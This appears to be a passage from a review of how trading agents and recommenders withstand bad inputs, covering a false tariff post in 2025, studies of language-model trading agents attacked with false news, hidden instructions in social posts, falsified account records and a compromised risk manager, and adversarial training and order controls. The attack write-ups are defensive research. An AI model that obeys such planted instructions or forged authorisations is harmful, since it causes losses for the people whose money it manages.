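The second event took place on 7 April 2025, when share prices were already falling because of new US tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning, a television interviewer asked a White House adviser whether President Trump would consider pausing the tariffs for 90 days, and he replied that the president would decide. GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) reports that at about 10:11, an account on X with some 1,100 followers posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. An account with more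 than 850,000 followers repeated the claim, the television channel CNBC showed it on screen, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC.

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, gained more than $2.5 trillion in value within seven minutes, then lost it when the White House denied a false report that Trump would pause tariffs. The rise and fall took 15 minutes, according to NDTV's *This Is Madness*. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes a swing of 8% in about half an hour, and Axios' *Two days of historic volatility roil the markets* (2025) gives the rise as 8.3% in 34 minutes. A rise that long must have begun well before the first known post, so the false post can't explain all of it.

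Trading programs almost certainly took part in the 2025 swing, since they do much of the trading on any day, but this is an assumption. The accounts from that morning describe people shouting and cheering on trading floors. Those accounts also show why checking a second source gives limited protection, since the reports of the headline on X, CNBC and Reuters all had the same origin.

### How an agent turns text into an order

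*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested false text on models that predict share prices from tweets. The researchers searched for small wording changes that kept a tweet's meaning similar, then added the altered tweet to the model's input. The altered tweets misled three prediction models and caused large losses in a trading simulation.

Newer systems are agents built on a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A typical agent works in a loop:

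1. A program collects prices, news, social media posts and the account's cash and holdings, and writes them out as text.
2. It adds instructions, such as the goal and the permitted risk.
3. The language model produces a decision, for instance to buy five Microsoft shares.
4. The program converts the decision into an order and sends it to a broker.
5. It records the trade in a file that the agent reads the next time.

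This design has two weaknesses that the price predictors did not have. The model receives news and instructions as the same kind of text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker hides in a post, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent also reads its own records, so one false entry can affect every later decision.

### Agents whose scores barely moved

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 12 language models on clean and altered cryptocurrency prices, which allows a comparison of random and structured noise. The random condition added Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2% to prices and occasional false spikes to trading volume. A mixed condition combined noise with altered trends and false breakouts, in which the price seems to leave its usual range. The last condition inserted coordinated false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as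 buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines total return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades and the largest fall in value.

| Model | Clean prices | Gaussian noise | Mixed | Coordinated false signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
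| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Seven other models | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

Seven models scored between 32 and 34.3 in every condition. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these agents hardly traded or just bought and held, which would make them robust only because they ignored the data. This is the most likely explanation, since the seven ranged from a small open model to Grok 4.1 Fast, which came second in the benchmark overall. But the evidence for it comes from the scores rather than from a count of the agents' trades.

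Yuan and colleagues credit GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 with stable, active strategies. But the three models, which come from different companies, scored within half a point of one another on clean prices, which could also mean that they shared a simple fixed strategy. Comparing their scores with those of a program that never trades and one that buys once and holds would help show which explanation is right.

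Gemma3-27B is the only model that the noise clearly harmed. Random noise lowered its score by 28.5 points, while the coordinated signals lowered it by 7.5. This reverses the pattern in image classifiers and price predictors, but the evidence is weak. The two perturbations were not matched in size, and independent 2% errors are large for a trader who looks at price changes, because a return calculated from two such prices has an error of about 2.8%. The false signals were also the same for every model, so they were far from the worst case. The strongest reason for doubt is that Gemma3-27B recovered to 53.6 in the mixed condition, which also contained noise. Each model had only one run on six cryptocurrency tasks, so chance may account for much of the drop.

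### False news and false account records

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) altered what agents read about the world and their own accounts. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks in a replay of October's prices, without fees. The "adaptive" agent chose which tools to use and when, while the "procedural" agent always went through the same stages of analysis, decision and order. The table gives total returns for the month in per cent.

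| What the researchers altered | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, altered | Procedural, clean | Procedural, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and posts | 11.59 | 5.26 | no clean run | 5.83 |
| Record of past trades | 7.81 | 1.88 | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| Reported current holdings | 7.81 | 9.83 | 0.91 | −61.02 |

False stories about crises and breakthroughs more than halved the adaptive agent's return, though it still made money. Its largest holding reached 77% of the portfolio with the false stories, compared with 80% with genuine news and 39% with no added news, so the agent bet about as heavily on false stories as on genuine ones.

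The procedural agent tested by Yan and colleagues earned 5.83% with false news but under 1% in its clean runs elsewhere in the study. Either the false news helped it or the runs differed in some other way, so these results don't support their conclusion that the agent's fixed stages partly shielded it from false news.

False records of the agents' holdings did the most damage. The procedural agent's records always showed that it owned a certain stock, so it kept selling. Once it had no shares left, each further sale was a short sale, a bet that the price would fall. The price rose, and the agent lost about three-fifths of its money. The adaptive agent's records always showed that it owned none of the stock, so it kept buying, which happened to increase its profit because the market was rising. Because the two agents received opposite errors, the difference in their results doesn't show which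 design is safer.

An account record that never changes is like a stuck sensor, and a software fault could cause it without any attacker. The error is easy to detect, because in the experiment a separate file held a correct record of the trades throughout, and comparing the two before each order would have exposed the mismatch. Even without that check, a cap on position size would have limited the loss.

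### Random posts and one-sided posts

In some trading systems, several analyst agents each read one kind of information and write a report, and one or more coordinator agents combine the reports into a decision. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far false posts spread through such a system. The system traded Apple shares over one month in 2021, with separate analysts for social media, news and company financial accounts.

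Their design comes close to a fair comparison of random and structured noise. Each false post was optimistic or pessimistic at random in one condition and strongly pessimistic in the other. The number of posts was the same in both, and false posts made up 15% to 75% of what the social media analyst read. The researchers also tested several arrangements of the agents against the pessimistic posts. The table gives results at 75%, averaged over five runs with the model gpt-4o-mini. Forecast changes are on the system's own scale, and return changes are in percentage points over the month.

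| Posts and system | Change in social analyst's forecast | Change in final forecast | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one coordinator | +0.28 | +0.36 | +1.7 |
| Pessimistic, one coordinator | −1.41 | −0.59 | −4.4 |
| Pessimistic, single agent reading everything | – | −1.39 | −5.4 |
| Pessimistic, two coordinators | −1.29 | −0.48 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic, separate bull and bear coordinators | −1.06 | −0.59 | −1.3 |
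| Pessimistic, three overlapping coordinators | −1.28 | −0.40 | −0.8 |

With one coordinator, the pessimistic posts moved the analyst's forecast five times as far as random ones did. Less than half of that shift reached the final forecast, because the coordinator also read two reports that the posts had not affected. The single agent had no such separation, and the posts moved its forecast more than twice as far.

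However, the measure of belief may understate the effect of random posts because it averages signed changes. A forecast that rises by 1 one day and falls by 1 the next counts as unchanged. Counting "rise" predictions hid the effect of random noise on price predictors in the same way. The returns do support the conclusion, since random posts did not lower the average return at any of the five levels.

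The three coordinators each focused on a different pair of reports. One of them, presumably the one focused on news and company accounts, hardly changed its forecast under attack, which steadied the final decision. The bull coordinator looked only for reasons to buy, and the bear coordinator looked only for reasons to sell. With these two, the final forecast was about as pessimistic as with a single coordinator, but the loss was much smaller, so a system's forecast does not reliably indicate how much it will lose.

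In a repeat of the experiment with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one-sided posts again did far more harm than random ones, and the single agent again fared worst. But the two-coordinator system let through much more of the false pessimism with Qwen, with a final shift of −0.88 instead of −0.48.

### Where false content entered and when voting failed

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks at several points in a multi-agent system that decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The tests covered Bitcoin and Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla shares over 61 trading days in early 2026. The success rate below is the share of days on which an attack produced the intended decision, counting only days when the clean system chose differently.

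| Point of entry | Aim: sell | Aim: buy |
|---|---|---|
| False articles read by the news analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Hidden instructions in posts read by the social media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| A researcher made to argue for one side | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| A trader made to reverse its conclusions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| False authorisation given to the risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Anyone who can publish online can carry out the first two attacks, while the other three require access to an agent's instructions or input. The risk manager failed almost completely because the attacker had this access and because no other agent could overrule the risk manager's final decision. Na and colleagues suggest separating the safety check from the final decision.

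Raising the share of false articles from 10% to 80% increased the success rate for buying only from 19.1% to 30.6%.

A second experiment compared ways of combining three analysts' reports, including a majority vote with no coordinator and a single agent that read all the reports and decided. False articles meant to make a system based on GPT-4.1 sell succeeded on 0.7% of days with voting, compared with 5.6% with the single agent. Articles meant to make it buy succeeded more often with voting, at a rate of 44.2% compared with 23.6% with the single agent.

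Suppose the market and news analysts vote to hold and the social media analyst votes to buy, so the system holds. If false articles change the news analyst's vote to "buy", two of the three votes are for buying. The attacker gets a majority by influencing only one analyst because another had already voted to buy. At least one of the two unaffected analysts voted to buy on 44.6% of the days that counted, which almost exactly matches the success rate.

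The voting system's strong resistance to false votes to sell probably has the same cause. The clean system decided to hold on 96% of 305 occasions and to sell on only one, so a false vote to sell rarely had a second vote to support it. Like the models with flat scores in TraderBench, it was hard to influence partly because it seldom traded.

When Na and colleagues influenced two of the three analysts, attempts to use false news or posts to make the system buy succeeded 68.7% of the time. An attacker may need only one false report to influence two analysts. If the report appears both in the news and on social media, as one did in April 2025, it reaches both analysts, and they seem to confirm each other.

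Letting analysts revise their reports after reading one another's could also spread an error. With a Qwen model, false articles meant to cause selling succeeded on 29.0% of days in a system with this step, compared with 16.7% when one agent read the original reports.

### Why a changed decision may cost nothing

Na and colleagues also calculated how each changed decision would affect a $100,000 account. In four of the five attacks on roles, the median effect of a successful attack was $0. Attacking the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but the account lost an average of only $43 per attempt.

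This follows from the trading rule, which kept the account either fully invested in one asset or entirely in cash. Changing "hold" to "buy" did nothing if the account already held the asset, and neither did changing "hold" to "sell" if it was in cash. A change that did alter the position could help or hurt. If the price moves by 1% during a day in the wrong position, the account gains or loses about $1,000, depending on the direction.

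The calculation changed one day at a time, though, and a real attacker could continue. Under sustained false news, the voting system's return fell by 12.0 percentage points over the three months, or about $12,000 on the same account. Before the attack, it had beaten a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 points. It issued only 11 buy orders across all five assets, so much of that advantage probably came from holding cash while prices fell. The false news led it to invest, and its return ended up close to buy-and-hold's.

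Large losses can also occur without a change from "buy" to "sell". In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the losses depended on how much the agents bought or sold, which a success rate based on three possible decisions can't measure.

### Short tests on well-known companies

Two of these simulations covered one month each, and another covered three months. All of them used recorded prices that did not react to the agents' orders. Much of the result therefore depends on which way the market moved. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that in a falling market a pessimistic story may agree with the facts and could save money. Their five runs all used the same month, so repetition reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but the results still depend on that month.

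They used 2021 data, and a language model released in 2024 may have learned from its training text how Apple's shares performed that year. This could make the clean system look better than it would in live trading. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on days after their models' training data ended.

They also repeated the attacks on GPT-4.1 three times on a sample of days, and success rates typically varied by 4 to 5 percentage points. This variation is small compared with the risk manager's 95% or more, but it matters for attacks with rates near 20%. The repeated runs all included an attack, so they don't show how often the system's decision changes without one. Some of the apparent successes may be such changes, and running the clean system twice would show how often they occur.

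The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026. gpt-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, while the most recent models in TraderBench date from around the end of 2025. Newer models may be better at ignoring instructions hidden in a post. A plausible false headline is a harder problem because it contains no instruction to ignore. In April 2025, one such headline deceived professional traders and two large news organisations.

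All the companies in the two multi-agent studies are also among the most widely covered in the world. An attacker would need to publish many false articles to supply a tenth of the news about Apple. If a small company gets only one or two articles a week, a single false one might be most of what the agent reads about it. None of these experiments tested that case.

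## Training and limiting trading systems so that they withstand bad inputs

Developers can train a trading model to react less to bad inputs and add controls outside the model that limit the damage when it still makes a wrong decision. The training methods differ mainly in what they let an adversary change: the model's learned features, the conditions of a simulated market, or the economy behind that market.

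### Perturbing a stock predictor's learned features

Adversarial training was first used in stock prediction to improve accuracy rather than to stop an attacker. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, began with an LSTM whose loss fell steadily on its training data but only fluctuated around its starting level on later data. They argued that a recorded price is one of many that trading could have produced at about that moment, so a model should make the same prediction for slightly different prices.

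The model receives 11 numbers, such as the ratio of the opening price to the closing price, for each of up to 15 days. It condenses them into a list *e* of at most 64 learned features and computes a score *ŷ* = *w·e* + *b*. It predicts a rise if the score is positive and a fall if it is negative.

Adversarial training of image classifiers perturbs the input. Feng and colleagues perturb *e* instead, for two reasons. A gradient for the inputs has to pass back through every day of the series, which is slow, and perturbations on different days might interact in ways they couldn't control. With *y* = 1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, the ordinary loss on an example is max(0, 1 − *yŷ*), and training minimises

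loss on *e* + β × loss on (*e* + *r*) + a penalty on large parameters,

where *r* is the most harmful perturbation of length ε and β sets its importance.

Because the score is linear in *e*, *r* points along *w* or directly against it and lowers *yŷ* by ε‖*w*‖. If ‖*w*‖ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the score of a correct prediction drops from 0.3 to 0.2, and its loss rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The loss rises by the same 0.1 for every stock on every day, unless the score is high enough for the ordinary loss to be zero. That seems to be rare, because the trained model's scores stayed roughly between −0.6 and 0.6. The method is therefore close to ordinary training with more weight on prediction errors and an extra penalty on the length of *w*. This may well reduce overfitting, but it doesn't seem to simulate random price movements.

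The tests used 88 heavily traded US stocks from 2014 and 2015, and 50 US stocks from 2007 to 2016. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Training | 88 stocks | 50 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 54.90 | 51.94 |
| Random perturbations added | 55.08 | 52.43 |
| Adversarial perturbations added | 57.20 | 53.05 |

Chosen perturbations helped more than random ones, but the comparison changes two things at once, because the random perturbations were applied to the inputs and the chosen ones to the learned features. On the 88 stocks, the randomly perturbed model's accuracy also had a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, about the size of the gap between the two models.

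In percentage terms, the attacks reduced the ordinary model's accuracy more than four times as much as the adversarially trained model's. But Feng and colleagues also generated these attacks in the learned features, so the result is little evidence of how the models would handle altered prices. They also left out days when a price moved by less than about half a per cent, which a trader can't identify in advance, and did not measure profit.

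### A market maker trained against the market

A market maker continuously offers to buy a stock slightly below its current price and to sell it slightly above. When both offers trade, it earns the difference, called the spread. When only one offer trades, the market maker builds up an inventory that may lose value.

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained market makers in a simulated market with 200 time steps per episode. The price moves randomly around a trend, the drift *b*. Offers at a distance δ from the price trade at a rate of

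*A* × e^(−*k*δ),

where *A* is the rate at which orders arrive and *k* describes how quickly trading falls off with distance. With the standard values *A* = 140 and *k* = 1.5, an offer 0.7 from the price trades about 49 times per episode. Offers on both sides would then earn about 2 × 49 × 0.7 = 69. An inventory of 10 units during a steady downward drift of 5 per episode would lose 50, most of that profit.

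The researchers turned this into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At every step, an adversary observes the market maker's inventory and sets *b*, *A* and *k* within fixed ranges. Both players learn simultaneously by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that earn more. When the adversary controlled only the drift *b*, it learned to make the price fall as fast as possible whenever the market maker held stock, and to make it rise whenever the market maker had sold stock it didn't own. This agrees with their analysis of a one-step game, where the expected payoff includes the term *b* × inventory, so the most harmful drift is always at one end of its range.

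In response, the market maker learned to keep its inventory small. The table shows the averages and standard deviations of the results in the standard market. The Sharpe ratio here is average wealth divided by its standard deviation.

| Training | Final wealth | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
| Random conditions in each episode | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 |
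| Adversary sets *A* only | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 |
| Adversary sets *k* only | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 5.27 | 7.92 |
| Adversary sets *b* only | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 |
| Adversary sets all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 |
| Standard market, penalty on inventory | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 |

Training against the full adversary reduced the market maker's average wealth by 3% and nearly halved the variation. The market maker learned nothing useful from an adversary that could only reduce trading, because fewer trades mean less profit whether or not the inventory is large. A plain penalty on inventory achieved almost as much as the full adversary (last row). The adversary's advantage is that the designer doesn't have to choose the size of that penalty, but they do have to choose the ranges for *b*, *A* and *k*.

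Spooner and Savani also tested the market makers in markets with random conditions. The variance of wealth rose by 98% for those trained in the standard market and by 86% for those trained on random conditions, so training on random conditions helped only a little. They report that adversarially trained market makers did better in these markets too, but they give detailed figures only for the standard market.

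*Robust Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2023) replicated the work with a different learning algorithm, confirming the main result but contradicting some of the others. Training against the full adversary raised the Sharpe ratio from 5.93 to 16.54 and lowered the average return by 14%. But random conditions alone raised the ratio to 14.79 and lowered the return by only 9%, and even an adversary limited to *A* raised the ratio to 13.35. Whether a market maker needs an adversary may therefore depend on how it learns. When the market maker could also stop quoting, it rarely did, and the Sharpe ratio hardly changed.

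### Nineteen markets, and the worst of them

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, tested the method in 19 simulated markets. Many of these were more realistic than in the original study because orders could arrive in clusters and trades could move the price. On the main measure, average wealth in the worst tenth of runs, the original adversarial method beat training on random conditions in only 9 of the 19 markets.

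Random training won in all five markets with a downward drift, and adversarial training won in all six with an upward drift. Yang and Xu's results suggest that the agents' final positions explain this pattern. The randomly trained agent typically ended an episode with a short position of about 1.5 units, compared with about 0.5 units for the adversarially trained agent, so it gained more when the price fell. The number of markets each method wins therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind the test includes. Yang and Xu give a more complicated explanation, blaming clustered orders, strong drift combined with frequent trading, and the adversary's concentration on a few bad markets.

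Adversarial training is meant to improve an agent's score in its worst market rather than to win in most markets. Of the 19 markets, both agents scored lowest in the one that combined rising prices with few orders. The randomly trained agent scored −1.81 there and the adversarially trained agent scored 1.01, so the method worked as intended.

Yang and Xu's version also let the adversary control the clustering and price impact, and gave the market maker an LSTM to interpret recent events. It beat the original method in all 19 markets and random training in 18, and its lowest score was 7.09. Because Yang and Xu changed both the adversary and the network, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

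### An adversary that changes the economy

The simulated markets above follow a few equations. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, instead trained a network to generate market data from 46 US economic indicators, such as interest rates. It works in four stages:

1. An encoder compresses market data and indicators into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder learns to rebuild the market data from that list.
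2. A forecaster learns how the compressed numbers change over time.
3. A generator produces new compressed numbers from the indicators, past market data and random noise. A discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns to make this harder.
4. The decoder turns the result into returns, price ranges and trading volumes.

The correlations between the generated market data and the indicators differed from the real ones by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.31 for the best rival generator. This is still a large error for a quantity that lies between −1 and 1, so a simulated crisis may not look much like a real one.

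During training, an adversary makes limited changes to the indicators, and the generator produces a market to match the changed indicators. Xia and colleagues hide the changes from the trading agent because economic statistics appear too slowly to describe the conditions a trader faces on a given day.

In theory, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the true indicators and updates it as prices arrive. In practice, a network estimates several quantiles (points that divide a distribution into shares). It is trained against a five-day moving average of returns because training with unsuitable targets failed to converge. The output is closer to a forecast of the likely range of returns than to an estimate of interest rates or inflation. To stabilise learning, each player also trains against an average of its opponent's past strategies, a method called fictitious self-play.

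In the test, which covered 2021 to 2024, the agent traded nine funds that track metals, gold, natural gas, commodities, US shares and currencies. Once a day it bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stayed out. The table shows the published results in per cent, averaged over the nine funds. Drawdown is the largest fall in the account's value from a peak.

| Method | Annual return | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|
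| Buy and hold | −0.2 | 35.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (DQN) | 9.7 | 25.5 |
| Belief and self-play, no adversary or generator | 10.4 | 23.2 |
| The same, with an adversary altering what the agent sees | 8.9 | 20.6 |
| Generator with random changes to the indicators | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Generator and adversary, no self-play | 9.1 | 25.2 |
| Full method | 16.5 | 17.8 |

Chosen changes to the indicators worked better than random ones made with the same generator, which is the fairest comparison of chosen and random changes in any of these studies. The full method had the highest return on seven of the nine funds and the smallest drawdown on five. Among the versions that kept the generator, performance fell the most when self-play was removed, so having an adversary does not guarantee a better strategy.

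The results are less certain than they appear from the averages. The published table has no measure of variation between training runs, and three of the funds hold US shares and tend to move together. Two different methods have identical figures for the British pound fund on all three measures, which looks like a copying error. Xia and colleagues also claim an advantage in extreme events such as the COVID pandemic, but their example is the volatile market of 2022, and the crash of March 2020 fell in the period they used for validation.

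### The price of preparing for the wrong market

On the gold fund, training with the adversary that altered the agent's observations was a worse way to reduce risk than investing less. The agent trained this way earned 1.4% a year with a drawdown of 2.8%, while the same agent trained without an adversary earned 9.3% with a drawdown of 11.1%. An investor who put a quarter of the money into the second strategy and kept the rest in cash would have had about the same drawdown as with the first, but a return of 2.3%.

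This is probably because this adversary could give the agent price combinations that no market would produce. If every position can lose money for no reason, the safest strategy is to trade very little. The generator restricts the adversary to markets that at least resemble past ones.

Robust methods usually allow for errors of equal size in every direction, but a trader's own large purchase tends to push the price up rather than down. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, Ma and Huang (2025) propose sets of possible errors that reflect this direction, and report better returns relative to risk in trading experiments.

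Training a network to withstand bad cases can also leave its average performance almost unchanged. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, trained networks to hedge an option, which means trading shares to offset the risk of having sold it. Their adversary could give more weight to the simulated price histories on which the network did worst, alter the histories, or do both. In a market that drifted away from the training data, reweighting the histories reduced the average loss in the worst cases by 9.6%, altering them reduced it by 13.1%, and doing both reduced it by 19.2%. The average result worsened by only about 1%.

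The gains were less reliable when Schneider and colleagues simulated markets from models fitted to the prices of five US stocks. The combined training reduced risk in six of ten comparisons with ordinary training and made no difference in three.

The improvement from combining two kinds of change is consistent with the market-making results, where protection depended on what the adversary could control. For example, a market maker trained against thin trading was no better prepared for a falling price. None of these studies tested trained agents on a stuck price feed or a false headline, and an agent that has learned to keep a small inventory may still misread both.

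### Controls that don't depend on the prediction

A data check can stop some bad inputs before they reach the model. The simplest version compares each price with a second source and stops trading if they disagree. Working feeds differ slightly because of delays, so the check must allow small differences. A tolerance of 0.05% would catch a stuck price once the market had moved by more than that, but would miss the 0.02% changes that caused errors in the price predictors tested by Nehemya and colleagues. Filters trained to recognise altered data did poorly in the same study. For news, a second source helps only if its information has a different origin from the first. Likewise, a vote among agents helps only if they use information from different origins.

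Order limits apply after the model has decided, so they hold however confident the model is. Suppose a program may send orders of at most $20,000, hold at most $200,000 of one stock, and bid at most 2% above the last price. If a false headline makes it buy as fast as it can, it reaches the holding limit after ten full-size orders and stops. If the price then falls by 8%, it loses $16,000.

The price limit is weaker if its reference price comes from the faulty feed. If the feed shows $110 for a stock that trades at $100, the program may bid up to $112.20. The reference price should come from a separate source.

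A kill switch cancels a program's waiting orders but doesn't reverse completed trades. In the example, the firm would still own $200,000 of shares, and somebody would have to decide when to sell them. A market maker that stops trading also can't use new trades to reduce its inventory.

### What the rules require

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). Its main requirements for limiting damage are these:

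- Firms must block orders whose price falls outside set limits or whose value or volume is unusually large, and must limit the number of messages they send to an exchange.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable a strategy until a member of staff turns it back on.
- Firms must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. They also need to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.
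- Firms must reconcile their own trading logs with information from exchanges, clearing members and others.

The last requirement would help against false account records like those that misled the language-model agents.

The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, including those that pass this access on to customers. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an apparently mistaken price or size, and apparent duplicates. A broker therefore has to check a customer's orders whatever model produced them. According to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, firms test these controls periodically, and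 the tests support a yearly certification by the chief executive.

Both rules leave the firm to choose most of the limits, which need to be tight enough to protect it without blocking good trades. Small losses can also add up without any single order breaching a limit. A program that makes 50 trades a day of $20,000 each and loses 0.1% on each one loses $1,000 a day, although every order looks normal. A limit on total losses would eventually stop it.

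### What the required tests leave out

The EU regulation also requires a firm to test, before deployment, that its algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and that it continues to work in stressed markets. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. This yearly test measures capacity, so a system can pass it and still make a bad trade because a price it received was wrong.

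Neither the EU regulation nor the US rule requires firms to test with altered prices, a stuck feed or false news, or to search for worst-case inputs. Neither limits how far a model's accuracy may fall under noise. A firm could run such tests as part of its general duty to look for unintended behaviour, but it could also comply without them.

In February 2026, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading, including order controls, testing and the use of AI. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's note on the briefing, notes that the 2017 regulation doesn't mention AI explicitly. ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments, but the briefing is not binding.

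A more direct test would replay recorded market data through a corrupted feed to the whole system, with its limits switched on. The developer would measure how much money the system lost before a control stopped it, and how often the same controls stopped it when the data was correct.

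## Recommenders with noise added to their user and item embeddings

If a recommender identifies users and items only by ID number, its inputs can't be changed slightly. Replacing user 17 with user 18 makes the record about a different person, who may need a different recommendation. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds noise to the embeddings that the model learns for each user and item. Feng and colleagues also perturbed learned features, in a stock predictor, but they could have perturbed the prices instead.

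### Learning a ranking from pairs

Their model was matrix factorisation, with its dot-product scores, and they trained it with Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a loss that compares items in pairs. Each training example consists of a user *u*, an item *i* that the user has interacted with, and an item *j* drawn at random from the rest. If *x* is the score of *i* minus the score of *j*, the loss is

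−ln σ(*x*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The loss is close to zero when *i* scores far above *j* and large when the order is wrong. BPR assumes only that *i* should rank above *j*, not that the user dislikes *j*.

The user at (1, 1) from the earlier ranking example has clicked item A at (0.60, 0.50) but not item C at (0.20, 0.40). The scores are 1.10 and 0.60, so *x* = 0.50 and the loss is 0.47.

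Suppose an adversary can move each of the three embeddings by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1. To a first approximation, the adversary does the most harm by moving A's embedding in the opposite direction to the user's, C's embedding in the same direction as the user's, and the user's embedding away from A's and towards C's. The gap *x* then shrinks from 0.50 to 0.19, and the loss rises to 0.60. If the limit is 0.2, C ranks above A after the same moves.

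### Random and worst-case noise of the same length

He et al. compared random and worst-case noise on models trained on data from Pinterest, an image-sharing site, and Gowalla, a check-in service with 54,156 users and 52,400 places in the data. They capped the Euclidean length of the noise added to each embedding at ε. They computed the worst-case noise with a single gradient step on training pairs, without using the test data.

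On Gowalla with ε = 0.4, random noise lowered the NDCG of the top 100 places by 1.6% and worst-case noise lowered it by 21.2%, about 13 times as much. If the embeddings had 64 numbers, as in the main experiments of *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, the √*d* rule for image classifiers would suggest a factor of about 8 for a single score. The factor for NDCG may be larger because small random changes move a relevant item up almost as often as down. At ε = 1, worst-case noise lowered NDCG by 55.4%, about 5.5 times the roughly 10% fall that the paper reports for random noise.

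The same worst-case noise at ε = 1 reduced accuracy on the training pairs by only 5.1%. He and colleagues conclude from results like this that the model had learned a complicated function that fits the training data but generalises badly. That may be true, but the two measures would fall by very different amounts in any case. A place that drops from 50th to 500th out of 52,400 still ranks above 99.0% of the others, down from 99.9%, so it will rank higher in nearly every random pairing. But it has left the top 100 and no longer adds anything to NDCG.

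### Adversarial Personalized Ranking, step by step

The defence that He and colleagues propose, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), is adversarial training applied to the embeddings:

1. Draw a user *u*, a chosen item *i* and another item *j*.
2. Compute the gradient Γ of the loss for each of the three embeddings, and set each perturbation to Δ = εΓ/‖Γ‖. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, this keeps the proportions of the gradient as well as its signs.
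3. Compute *x′*, the gap between the two scores with the perturbations added.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the original embeddings to reduce −ln σ(*x*) − λ ln σ(*x′*), plus the usual penalty on large parameters. The weight λ sets the importance of the perturbed loss.

Write *p* for the user's embedding, *q* for an item's, and η for the learning rate. Leaving out the penalty, the update to the user's embedding is

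*p* ← *p* + η[(1 − σ(*x*))(*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ) + λ(1 − σ(*x′*))(*q*ᵢ + Δᵢ − *q*ⱼ − Δⱼ)].

The first term is the ordinary BPR update, which shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly. If the gap *x* is 6, the factor 1 − σ(*x*) is 0.0025. If the perturbation cuts the gap to 2, the corresponding factor in the second term is 0.12, or 48 times as large. APR therefore keeps learning from pairs that barely affect BPR's updates.

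*Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) measured these factors on a set of Amazon ratings. After a few epochs (passes through the data), the ordinary factor was below 0.01 for more than 85% of training examples. The adversarial factor was still above 0.1 for more than 90% of them after 100 epochs of APR.

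This also helps explain why APR starts from an ordinary model, which He and colleagues trained with BPR for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the ordinary updates are large enough, and there is no overfitting for the perturbations to correct.

### Gains in accuracy and robustness

To test APR, He and colleagues held out one interaction per user on Gowalla, Pinterest and the business review site Yelp, then continued training the same BPR model with either BPR or APR. Further training with BPR made little difference. APR, with ε = 0.5 and λ = 1, beat BPR by 11.2% on average across NDCG and the hit ratio, which is the share of users whose held-out item appears in the list. Setting the noise limit ε much above 1 damaged the model.

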